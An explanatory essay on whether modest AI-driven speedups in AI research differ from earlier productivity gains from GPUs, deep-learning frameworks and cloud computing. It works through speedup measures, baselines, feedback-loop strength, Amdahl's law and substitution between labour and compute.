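# Whether modest AI research speedups differ from past tool-driven productivity gains

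## What a research speedup is, and why 1.5x or 2x is disputed

AI developers use their own models in the research that leads to the next ones, to write and debug code, run experiments and help analyse the results. Developers and forecasters usually express the effect as a multiple. A 1.5x speedup means that research goes one and a half times as fast with AI assistance as without it. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company has a 1.5x speedup, so it makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Multiples of about this size also appear in developers' adopted or proposed warning thresholds, so it matters what they mean.

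Researchers have had large productivity gains from earlier tools, including GPUs (graphics chips that also suit neural network training), deep-learning frameworks (software that handles the routine mathematics of training) and cloud computing. Hardly anyone thought these gains were the start of a runaway process. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, sees today's AI assistants as a continuation of the same trend. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described search engines, code editors, autocomplete and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as parts of one smooth speedup. He said he had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in economic growth figures and could not find it, because each spread so gradually that growth stayed on its old curve, and he expects the same of AI.

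His host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a system able to fully replace a person would itself be labour, and that billions of extra workers are not comparable to one more invention. Karpathy replied that computers had also taken over human work, and that growth had continued as before. But Patel had said he did not mean current coding assistants, so his objection does not settle how to interpret a 2x gain from one of them.

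Writing about present assistants in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration" even if Claude, the company's model, never learns to choose good research problems. Their reason is that people who delegate the rest of the work can each steer far more of it. The argument rests on a real difference between assistants and graphics chips. Improving either one speeds up AI research, but better assistants are also what AI research produces. People dispute whether that difference matters at a speedup of 1.5x or 2x.

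### Four numbers for one change

Some of the disagreement arises because "2x" can refer to several quantities. Suppose a researcher named Ruth works 40 hours a week at an AI company. She spends 20 hours writing code and 20 reading, deciding which experiments to run, and interpreting results. The company then gives her and all her colleagues an assistant that lets them write code four times as fast. The *task speedup*, which is how many times faster a tool makes one kind of work, is 4x for writing code.

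The work that used to fill Ruth's week now takes 25 hours, 5 for the code and 20 for the rest. If she fills the hours she saves with more work in the same proportions, she gets 1.6 times as much done as before. This 1.6 is her *labour speedup*, the number of times faster she would have to work without the tool to match what she achieves with it.

She also needs *experiment compute* to try her ideas out, which is the computing used to test ideas rather than train the final model. The company has bought no new chips, so her experiments wait in a longer queue. *Research effort* is the combined input from people, AI systems and experiment compute, measured as one quantity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine the inputs this way so that data on what human researchers achieved can inform estimates of what AI researchers will add.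 Only some of the inputs have grown in Ruth's company, so research effort rises to less than 1.6 times its old level. This example assumes 1.3 times, but the true figure would depend on how well extra work can make up for the lack of new chips, which nobody has measured convincingly.

The last measure is the *progress speedup*, which is how many times faster AI systems improve than they would have without the tool. They improve because researchers find better algorithms and because companies train them with more computing power. If each accounts for half of the improvement, and the assistant makes only the algorithmic half go 1.3 times as fast, the systems improve 1.15 times as fast. Ruth's report of a 4x gain and her company head's report of 1.15x can therefore both be true.

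Published estimates also show a large speedup in one part of the work producing a smaller speedup overall. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* puts a labour speedup of 3x at roughly 1.6x in overall AI progress. This assumes that software accounts for two fifths of progress and that a shortage of computing power cancels a quarter of the added speed; if it cancelled half, the result would be 1.4x. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, consider a hypothetical AI that makes coding about 100 times as fast, and guess that research would go about five times as fast, since people would still wait for experiments and argue over the results. Their multiple covers only algorithmic progress, not growth in computing power. By their measure, the progress speedup at Ruth's company would be 1.3x. The 1.5x in AI 2027 also covers only algorithmic progress,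 so a reader who takes it for the pace of AI as a whole will overestimate that pace.

Measuring how fast AI systems improve also requires a scale of capability. A common choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in 2025.

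Even the labour speedup is less firm than Ruth's 1.6x suggests, because people change what they do once a tool makes some tasks faster. Suppose Ruth goes on coding for 20 hours a week. She now produces four times as much code, and repeating that week's work by hand would take 100 hours, which suggests a speedup of 2.5x. But she would never have chosen to write so much code by hand, and some of it is worth little. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calls a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Its analysis implies that the gain in value lies between the two figures, at least for someone who divides her time well and knows where the AI helps. In one of METR's worked examples, an engineer writes documents at the same speed as before but finishes code changes five times as fast. The speedup is 1.67x on the old mix of work and 3x on the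 new one, while the value of the engineer's day rises by a factor of 2.24.

Favaro and Clark report three figures from Anthropic, none of which is a progress speedup. The first is that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which they say almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The second comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer was that they produced about 4x as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That is close to a labour speedup, but it is self-reported, and Favaro and Clark think the truth was somewhat lower. The third figure, 52x, comes from a test in which the same model rewrote some training code. It measures how much faster the rewritten code ran, not how much faster anyone worked.

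### Faster than what?

Every speedup also needs a *baseline*, the year or set of tools it is measured against. A laboratory can correctly report both 1.2x against last year's tools and 2x against those of 2022, if last year's tools were already giving it about 1.7x over 2022's. Someone who hears 1.2x from one company and 2x from another may conclude that the second is far ahead, when the two are in the same position.

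The sources above use different baselines. METR gives an average workday in 2021 as its example. Anthropic asked its staff to imagine having no AI models at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare with a company that can use only AI systems from 2024 or earlier, so a 2x speedup over their baseline is a bigger claim than 2x over either of the others.

All of these baselines include GPUs. A researcher in 2021 already had GPUs, deep-learning frameworks and cloud computing, so a speedup "against no AI" is a gain on top of all three. Comparing that speedup with the gain from GPUs would require a second comparison, with a laboratory that has no GPUs. People who call 1.5x "just another tool gain" rarely make that comparison.

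A speedup can also be measured against the field's historical pace. METR (2025) asked forecasters about a two-year period in which every four months bring as much progress as one year did between 2018 and 2024. It measured progress in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing an older model would have needed to match a newer one without any new algorithms. The forecasters thought such a period unlikely in the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives their median probabilities as 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for skilled generalists.

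Effective compute rises with bigger budgets as well as better ideas, so a field could reach three times its historical pace because investors had paid for more chips, even if AI assistants contributed nothing. The *AI-attributable* part of a speedup is the part that would vanish if researchers lost their AI tools. AI can also speed up research without visibly accelerating progress. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need a 1.5x gain from AI just to keep improving at last year's rate, and an outsider watching its models would see no acceleration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace, and may not be a sign of an imminent takeoff. Karpathy expects roughly the same for the whole economy.

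### Gains that stop and gains that feed back

Suppose a company gets a better compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and its research goes 1.5 times as fast from then on. Work that would have taken three years takes two. The research doesn't improve the compiler, so the speed stays at 1.5x. This is a *one-off gain*, an increase in productivity that doesn't lead to further increases.

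A second company gets the same 1.5x speedup from an AI assistant. Its researchers use some of the extra speed to build a better assistant, which makes them faster still. This path from better AI to more research effort and back to better AI is a *feedback loop*. Both companies report 1.5x in the first year, and nobody can tell from that number what will happen in the third.

A feedback loop can still have little effect. Suppose a 10-point improvement in the company's AI speeds up research enough to yield another 3 points, those 3 yield another 0.9, and so on. The gains shrink each round, and the company ends up with a little over 14 points instead of 10. If the first 10 points led to 12 more, and those 12 to another 14.4, the gains would grow each round. The *loop strength* is the ratio of each gain to the one before it, which is 0.3 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Only a strong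 loop can produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster even though staff, computing and other outside inputs stay fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement, and that AI has done so for a long time. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers full of old ones. A feedback loop alone therefore doesn't distinguish AI from earlier tools such as compilers, and the case for a difference depends on how strong the loop is. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues answer that even fully automated research may not bring one if discoveries get harder as they accumulate or if some other input runs short.

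*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI assists research, that better AI strengthens this assistance, and that the process can sustain itself. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two. Anthropic's figures on code and output are good evidence that AI assists research, but its case for compounding is an inference from those figures.

### One name for several things

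Writers on both sides use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean different things. A METR note of July 2026 distinguishes three uses. Karpathy, Patel and Elon Musk apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make the growth rate keep rising. Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

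This explains some apparent contradictions. Karpathy says that recursive self-improvement has been under way for decades, while Favaro and Clark say "we are not there yet", but they need not disagree on the facts. Clark himself has used the term in two senses. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a newsletter in which he distinguishes a "maximalist" version, the autonomous design of a successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in AI laboratories' productivity.

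Lambert's position is easy to misread because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models now improve models and that the gains are large. But he denies that the loop is closed, that each round yields more than the last, and that it can keep running without losing efficiency to friction. He expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential in hindsight. The programmer Simon Willison uses a looser definition on his blog, "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison, 2026). Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found the same vocabulary applied to everything from a model that revises its own answers to one that carries out AI research.

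Whether a laboratory with a lasting 2x speedup from AI already has recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In Willison's sense, it does. In Clark's prosaic sense, it does only if the speedup is compounding. In the strict sense of *When AI builds itself*, it does not as long as people still choose the research. The METR economists stopped using the phrase as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

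## What GPUs, deep-learning frameworks and cloud computing added to AI research

GPUs shortened computing time, deep-learning frameworks reduced the work of turning ideas into working code, and cloud computing let people use many machines without buying them first. The evidence is best for GPUs because researchers timed the same computations on old and new hardware.

### GPUs

A computer trains a neural network by running some training examples through it, slightly adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and repeating this many times. In the 2000s most researchers did this on CPUs, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers. Training a large network could take weeks, so they kept their networks small or used a fraction of the data. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) listed four recent networks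 with between 1.6 million and 3.8 million parameters, and wanted to train one with 100 million.

Researchers could no longer rely on CPUs getting faster. Chips had begun to reach a limit on the power they could use, so manufacturers were adding cores instead of making each core faster. Extra cores help only if a programmer can divide the work among them, and in training each update depends on the one before. Raina and colleagues therefore divided the work within each update, which suits a GPU because it has many small cores that work at once. Their Nvidia GeForce GTX 280 had 240 cores, while the CPU in the same machine had two.

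People had to adapt their training methods to the card before its cheap computing power made training fast. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but the card spent only 0.5% of that time calculating. The rest was spent moving data between the computer's main memory and the card's own. The researchers therefore kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. For one of their two learning methods, they also devised a new algorithm that could run in parallel on the card.

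Most of the tests used deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. For the largest layer timed, with 45 million parameters, the CPU took almost 35 hours to process a million examples and the GPU took 29 minutes, a speedup of 72.6x. The speedup was only 12.9x for the smallest layer, because smaller matrices leave less work to do in parallel. It was about 10x for networks in which each unit is connected to only one patch of an image, since these also use many small matrices. Training a complete four-layer network with about 100 million parameters took around a day instead of several weeks.

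These figures also depend on the CPU baseline. The speedup for the largest layer rises from about 73x to about 130x when the GPU is compared with one core of the same CPU instead of two. Raina and colleagues reported a speedup of more than 100x for convolution, an operation common in image recognition, but they compared the GPU with code in C and Matlab, not with the highly tuned CPU library they had used for the deep belief networks. Their second learning method, sparse coding, ran 5 to 15 times as fast on the GPU, but the GPU ran the new algorithm and the CPU an older one, so the hardware may not account for the whole gain.

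A 70x speedup in training one kind of network did not make research 70 times faster, because researchers still had to choose the network, write the code and interpret the results. They also had little reason to keep training the same small networks just to finish sooner. Suppose a researcher used to train a network of three million parameters overnight and now trains one of 100 million parameters in a day. She waits longer for each result, but she can run an experiment that was previously out of reach. A measure of time saved would not capture this benefit.

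The best-known example is AlexNet, which won an image-recognition competition in 2012. Entrants had to label photographs from 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. The winning entry missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with 60 million parameters trained on 1.2 million images. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs, each with 3 gigabytes of memory.

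Networks of this type were not new, but Krizhevsky and colleagues write that using them on a large scale with high-resolution images had been "prohibitively expensive". If a CPU were 10 to 70 times slower than the two cards, in line with the speedups that Raina and colleagues measured, training AlexNet once would have taken roughly two months to a year. Raina and colleagues used different hardware and a different network, so the true figure could lie outside that range. Few people would attempt a project that needed many training runs if each took months.

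Even with GPUs, the size of the network depended on how much memory the cards had and how long the researchers were willing to wait. They expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

GPUs account for only part of what became possible in 2012, because AlexNet's success also depended on better algorithms. The researchers used a simpler formula for the output of each artificial neuron. In a test, a smaller network using this formula reached a given error rate in a sixth as many training steps. The researchers say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the traditional formula. They then gave up some of that speed to make the network more accurate on new images. They did this with dropout, which randomly switches off half the neurons in some layers during training and roughly doubled the number of steps.

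### How much of the growth in computing came from GPUs

The amount of computing used to train machine-learning systems began to grow much faster at about the time researchers adopted GPUs, as would be expected if GPUs made computing much cheaper. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much computing went into training each of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. The amount doubled every 21.3 months before 2010, roughly the pace at which chips were improving, and every 5.7 months after that. Over ten years, the earlier rate multiplies computing by about 50 and the later rate by about two million.

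The exact rates are uncertain. The trend before 2010 is based on only 19 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues warn that their dataset has biases and probably some mistakes. OpenAI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018 from 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues think their doubling time is longer partly because they treated a group of exceptionally large systems separately. But the change in pace is too big to be an accident of the data, since their 95% ranges for the doubling time are 17 to 29 months before 2010 and 4 to 9 months afterward.

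It is harder to say how much of the change GPUs caused, and the timing fits only loosely. Sevilla and colleagues trace the idea of training on GPUs to at least 2005 and consider it already common for large models by 2010, while OpenAI describes GPU use in machine learning as uncommon before 2012. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because choosing 2012 as the turning point barely changes the growth rate.

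A more serious problem is that a laboratory can switch from CPUs to GPUs only once. If every laboratory had switched in the same year, the computing used for training would have jumped that year and then returned to its old growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues instead find that growth sped up around 2010 and stayed faster for the next twelve years, with no jump. Laboratories adopted GPUs at different times, which would have spread the jump over several years, but probably not twelve.

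Doubling every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022 gives about 25 doublings, compared with about 7 at the old pace, so about 18 were extra. A 70x speedup is worth about 6 doublings and a 10x speedup about 3, so by this rough calculation the switch would account for between a sixth and a third of the extra growth. This assumes that researchers put all the added speed into larger training runs, and that GPUs afterwards improved at the same pace as the chips before them. If GPUs improved faster, they would account for a larger share.

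Much of the growth in the computing used to train AI models seems to have come from using more chips. OpenAI found that the computing used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold each year. It attributes some of this to GPUs and other specialised chips, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Epoch AI attributes 40% to 48% of the growth to the number of chips, depending on how many of the largest models it includes. In a separate analysis, it attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. If the two estimates are compatible, faster chips and everything else contributed about a quarter.

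The explanation for the early 2010s is less certain. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that developers saw good results when they scaled up deep learning and so pushed ahead with small but rapidly growing clusters of GPUs.

The exceptionally large systems also show how much money mattered. They began to appear in late 2015 with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and used 10 to 100 times as much computing as other notable systems of their time. Anyone could buy GPUs by then, but large companies trained these systems, and Sevilla and colleagues presume that their bigger budgets let them break from the earlier trend.

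GPUs therefore brought a one-off gain when researchers switched to them, followed by years of growth as chipmakers improved the hardware and companies bought more of it. That growth is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because it depended on rising spending. The part of it that comes from longer training runs may also end soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the largest language models will reach that length around 2027.

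### Deep-learning frameworks

Raina and colleagues redesigned their algorithms for one graphics card, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote their own GPU code for every operation in AlexNet's training. Most researchers once had to do some of this programming themselves to try a new kind of network. They also had to work out the mathematics of training it, which was slow and easy to get wrong.

The mathematics consists mainly of derivatives. To improve a network, the computer must calculate how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. Suppose a network simply multiplies its input by a single parameter, *w*. If the input is 3 and *w* is 2, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 1. When the output rises slightly, the error rises twice as fast. When *w* rises slightly, the output rises three times as fast.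 Multiplying the two rates shows that the error rises six times as fast as *w*, so the computer should reduce *w*.

A real network is a long chain of such operations, and the same multiplication works along the whole chain. *Automatic differentiation* is software that does this multiplication. It records the operations that turned the input into the error, looks up the rate of change for each one, and multiplies these rates from the end of the chain back to the beginning. If the researcher adds an operation in the middle, the software includes it the next time it runs. Someone working by hand would have to derive, program and check new formulas for the parameters that the change affects.

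Frameworks combine automatic differentiation with ready-made layers, the building blocks of a network. A researcher can ask for a convolutional layer of a certain size without writing the code for convolution on a GPU. Four frameworks show how the tools developed:

- **Theano**, from the University of Montreal, let researchers write a formula in the programming language Python. It derived the formulas for training and produced code for a CPU or a GPU.
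- **Caffe**, from the University of California, Berkeley, let them describe a whole network in a text file as a list of layers. Users also shared networks they had already trained, which others could adapt.
- **TensorFlow**, which Google released in 2015, represented a computation as a graph of operations that it could spread over many processors and machines.
- **PyTorch**, from Facebook, recorded the operations while an ordinary Python program ran. Researchers could use normal loops and conditions, and look for mistakes as they would in any other program.

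All four mainly saved labour. They also made better use of computing, since most researchers could not write GPU code that ran as fast as the code that came with a framework. The labour saved is hard to express as a single number, because researchers with a framework try many network variants that they would never have programmed by hand. These variants are much like METR's "Cadillac tasks".

The nearest comparison is with high-level programming languages, which let people write instructions in something like ordinary formulas and leave the details of the machine to a compiler. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) considered them the most powerful improvement in programming up to that time, and wrote that most observers credited them with "at least a factor of five in productivity". The figure is based on expert opinion rather than an experiment, and it concerns software in general.

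The comparison is still useful because high-level languages and frameworks remove the same kind of work. Brooks distinguished the *essential* difficulty of software, which is deciding exactly what a program should do, from the *accidental* difficulty of expressing that decision to a machine. High-level languages let programmers stop thinking about registers and memory channels, and frameworks let researchers stop deriving gradients (the derivatives for all the parameters) and moving data on and off a graphics card. People still have to decide which program or network is worth building. Even if frameworks made programming five times as fast, that would only be a task speedup.

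Brooks expected later programming languages to help less than the first high-level ones. The largest gain came when programmers stopped writing machine-level code, and later languages could only remove the smaller difficulties that remained. The same reasoning suggests that deep-learning frameworks brought most of their benefit early. Researchers who adopted Theano no longer had to derive gradients by hand. Those who later moved from Theano to PyTorch gained mainly convenience and easier debugging, which could still help a lot if they spent much of their time looking for mistakes.

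Brooks noted that computer performance for a given price had improved a millionfold in 30 years, or doubled about every 18 months. He wrote that no other technology had ever done this, and he saw no prospect of programmers' productivity doubling every two years. GPUs and frameworks fit the same pattern. Computing power grew for years, while labour-saving tools brought their largest benefit near the start.

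He also thought there was a limit to how much more tools could help. In his view, programmers in 1986 already spent most of their time thinking, and a computer ten times as fast would not change that. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, a reply to the essay, Luu reads him as claiming that at least half of programming's complexity is essential. If so, all later tools together could at most double productivity. Luu disputes this argument. The limit also applies only if programmers keep building the same sort of thing, and GPUs and frameworks led researchers to attempt networks they would not have considered before.

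Brooks was more hopeful about sharing finished software. If *n* people use a program instead of each writing their own, he argued, its developers' work counts *n* times. Krizhevsky and colleagues published their GPU code, and frameworks made such code available to anyone who installed them. Each user may gain only once, when she stops writing her own version, but the total saving grows as more people join the field, because each newcomer avoids the same work.

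### Cloud computing

Before cloud computing, a new internet company had to buy its own servers, storage and network equipment early in case the business took off, even though it would probably fail. Amazon changed this in 2006, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) began renting out storage in the spring and computing in the autumn. Customers could start with a small amount and add more as needed.

Renting GPUs costs less than buying them for a short experiment but can cost more in the long run. Suppose, with invented prices, that a GPU costs $10,000 to buy or $1 an hour to rent. A small AI laboratory that needs 100 GPUs for a week to test an idea would pay $1 million to buy them or $16,800 to rent them. If it rents and the idea fails, it has lost only the $16,800. If the idea succeeds and the laboratory keeps 100 GPUs busy day and night, renting becomes more expensive than buying after about 14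 months, leaving aside electricity and repairs.

The laboratory also saves time. With only one GPU of its own, it would need almost two years to do the same amount of computing. Renting 100 GPUs for a week costs no more than renting one for 100 weeks, so if the researchers can divide the work among the chips, they get their answer much sooner. Cloud computing thus reduces both the capital needed before a first test and the time spent waiting for its result.

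*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) examines what this change did to start-ups. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that new companies paid 100 to 1,000 times less for each unit of computing, storage and networking than companies had in the 1990s. Renting cannot explain a difference that large, because at any given time it costs more per unit than owning, so most of the difference presumably comes from the falling price of hardware. Renting let companies pay over time instead of up front. Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines until 2015 and then moved them to its own, because at that size owning was cheaper.

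Ewens and colleagues measured the effect of AWS using data on 8,961 start-ups that received their first venture funding between 2002 and 2010. AWS was useful to companies that worked mainly online, in sectors such as software, media and retail, but did little for companies that made drugs or semiconductors. The economists compared how funding changed after 2006 in the two groups of sectors, so that events affecting all start-ups would largely cancel out.

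First funding rounds shrank by 15% to 27% in the online sectors relative to the others. The economists think the true effect was probably larger, since some companies in those sectors had no use for AWS. But companies that survived for three years or more raised as much money in total as before. This supports the idea that cloud computing lowered the cost of first testing a business but not of running it.

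A cheaper first test also changes which ideas get one. Ewens and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an investor pays *X* for the first stage of a project and, if that goes well, *Y* for the second. A project that reaches the second stage then has a probability *p* of success, in which case it is worth *V*. The first stage is worth paying for only if its own chance of success is at least

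*X* / (*pV* − *Y*).

In their example, the second stage costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of producing a company worth $100 million, so reaching that stage is worth $30 million (40% of $100 million, minus the $10 million cost). If the first stage costs $4 million, the investor needs at least a 13.3% chance that it will succeed. If it costs $2 million, a 6.7% chance is enough. At the lower cost, investors would pay to test an idea with a 10% chance of passing the first stage, which they would not have done before.

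Investors behaved roughly in this way. In the online sectors, the number of first investments that venture capital firms made each year nearly doubled after 2006. The new start-ups were more likely to fail, but those that reached a second round of funding had gained nearly 20% more in value since the first than similar companies in other sectors. This suggests that investors were backing more long shots, not just worse companies. Investors also gave less attention to each start-up and were less likely to join its board.

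AI researchers who can rent GPUs face a similar choice, and they may also test more ideas that are unlikely to work. The start-up figures do not measure how many extra discoveries would result. If first rounds are 20% smaller, the same money pays for 1.25 times as many, but many of the additional attempts will fail. Companies that keep their chips busy all year also benefit less, because they have less reason to rent.

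### Comparing the gains

The figures for the three tools cannot be ranked because they measure different things. The GPU figure, 72.6, is a ratio of running times, the framework figure is an opinion about programmers' productivity taken from another source, and the cloud figure is a change in start-up funding. None of them measures how much faster research progressed. A laboratory that reports a 1.5x or 2x speedup from AI may therefore have gained more or less than earlier laboratories did from GPUs.

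| Tool | Input it made cheaper | Best measured gain | Kind of measure | One-off or continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in place of CPUs | Computing | 9.4x to 72.6x in training deep belief networks, from Raina and colleagues | Task speedup on one kind of computation | One-off |
| More and faster chips after the switch | Computing | Doubling time of 5.7 months after 2010, against 21.3 months before, from Sevilla and colleagues | Growth in training computing from all causes, including the switch to GPUs | Continuing while hardware improves and companies spend more |
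| Deep-learning frameworks | Labour | At least 5x for high-level languages, from Brooks | Expert opinion about a comparable tool | Mostly one-off for each user |
| Cloud computing | Capital and waiting time | First funding rounds 15% to 27% smaller, from Ewens and colleagues | Funding of start-ups, not AI research | One-off change from buying to renting |

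## How a gain on one task becomes a gain for research as a whole

A graphics card that runs one computation 70 times as fast and an assistant that triples the speed of coding each speed up one task. A laboratory's overall gain from either tool also depends on how much of the researchers' work it covers, and on how much extra labour helps without more chips.

### From one task to a researcher's whole job

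Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code, and a tool makes her three times as fast at it. In a project that used to take 100 hours, the coding drops from 40 hours to 13.3, while the other work still takes 60. The project now takes 73.3 hours, making her about 1.36 times as fast overall.

Computer scientists call this calculation *Amdahl's law* and use it to predict how much faster a whole program will run when one part of it speeds up. If a task takes a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the speedup of the whole is

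1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Ruth's labour speedup of 1.6x follows from the same formula, with half her time spent on code and a task speedup of 4x.

Even a tool that wrote code instantly would make the researcher only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60 hours of work would remain. Each improvement in the tool also helps less than the one before. Once coding is three times as fast, it takes up only 18% of her working time, so tripling its speed again makes her just 14% faster. Making the rest of her work 1.5 times as fast instead would make her 38% faster.

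The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends this reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. In his model, machines do some research tasks and people do the others, and a parameter θ sets how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the result. With θ = −1, a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines would do research 2.25 times as fast if those machines became infinitely productive. Amdahl's formula gives 1.5x because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same, whereas Jones lets the laboratory do far more of the tasks that have become cheap. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, and the rest need microscopes, buildings or materials, Jones's limit falls to 1.44x.

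In the model, research speeds up much more when machines take over work that people used to do. With infinitely productive machines, the speedup is at most 4x if they take over a quarter of the human tasks and 225x if they take over 90%. The range of tasks AI can take over therefore matters more than how good it is at any one of them.

The limits are this severe only if slow tasks hold research back. Jones cites his earlier work with Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and put θ near −1 for the median field. But they estimated it from differences among the people on a team, not among machines. Jones also notes that inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis in his own work would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He expects AI to help most in fields such as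 software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and least in fields where experiments take up much of the work. AI research involves a good deal of both thinking and experiments.

Jones takes small gains seriously. If technology raised living standards by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years instead of about 15 times. A speedup of less than 1.5x can therefore make a large difference in the long run, even if it never leads to further speedups.

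### From labour to research effort

The researcher who works 1.36 times as fast still needs chips to run her experiments. Suppose her company spends a third of its research budget on staff and two thirds on experiment compute, and that it would keep these shares whatever the two inputs cost. Economists would then write its research effort *E* in terms of labour *L* and experiment compute *C* as

*E* = *L*^(1/3) × *C*^(2/3).

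The exponents match the shares because a company that spends its money well gets the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input. Hiring 1% more labour costs a third of 1% of the budget, so it should raise research effort by about a third of 1%.

A labour speedup of 1.36x with no new chips therefore multiplies research effort by 1.36^(1/3), or about 1.11, so making coding three times as fast increases research effort as a whole by about 11%. On these assumptions, the company would need either 8 times the labour or about 2.8 times the experiment compute to double its research effort.

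The one-third share is only an assumption for the example, and the result changes with it. Jones notes that labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in official statistics for the United States and other rich countries, and that share would give 1.23x. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a best guess of 0.55 for labour's exponent and a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.7. An exponent of 0.55 gives 1.19x. At that value, doubling research effort takes 3.5 times the labour or 4.7 times the compute, so labour becomes the input that needs the smaller increase.

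GPUs and AI assistants relieve different shortages. GPUs gave researchers more computing for their money but didn't reduce the amount of code they had to write, at least until frameworks arrived. An assistant does some of the coding but doesn't supply more chips. It may even lengthen the wait for them, since people who code faster have more to test and the assistant itself needs chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues list this *inference compute*, the computing a trained model uses to do its work, as a possible bottleneck, along with data and the computing for final training runs. An assistant can also save computing, though, by making code run faster, as in Anthropic's test with rewritten training code.

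With the shares in the example, ten times as much experiment compute would multiply research effort by 4.6, and a 10x labour speedup would multiply it by 2.2. The shares were probably different when researchers first adopted GPUs, since a university group in 2009 spent far more on people than on processors. If computing made up a tenth of such a group's costs, a 70x gain in computing would have multiplied its research effort by only about 1.5. The tenth is an invented figure, and the formula is unreliable over so large a change. The calculation also leaves out the value of networks that no one could have trained before. Still, it shows how a 70x gain from hardware and a 1.5x labour speedup from AI could have effects of a similar size.

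### How well extra labour can replace computing

All these figures assume constant shares, which is a middle case. Researchers with more time might need less computing, because they could design experiments more carefully, run them on small models, or drop weak ideas before testing them. Or they might find that every promising idea still needs a large test, in which case working faster would only mean that they start waiting for computing sooner.

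Economists describe these possibilities with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how much a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and the company responds by using 2% more computing per worker, σ is 2. When σ is 1, the share of spending on each input stays constant as prices change. When σ is below 1, the inputs are poor substitutes, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

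The table shows what happens to research effort in the example when labour speeds up and experiment compute stays fixed.

| Labour speedup | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36x | 1.10x | 1.11x | 1.11x |
| 4x | 1.33x | 1.59x | 1.78x |
| 10x | 1.43x | 2.15x | 2.96x |
| 100x | 1.49x | 4.64x | 16x |

How well labour can replace computing hardly matters at a speedup of 1.36x, but it matters more than anything else at 100x, because research effort can never pass 1.5x in the left-hand column and has no limit in the other two. A laboratory with a modest speedup therefore cannot tell from that speedup which column it is in.

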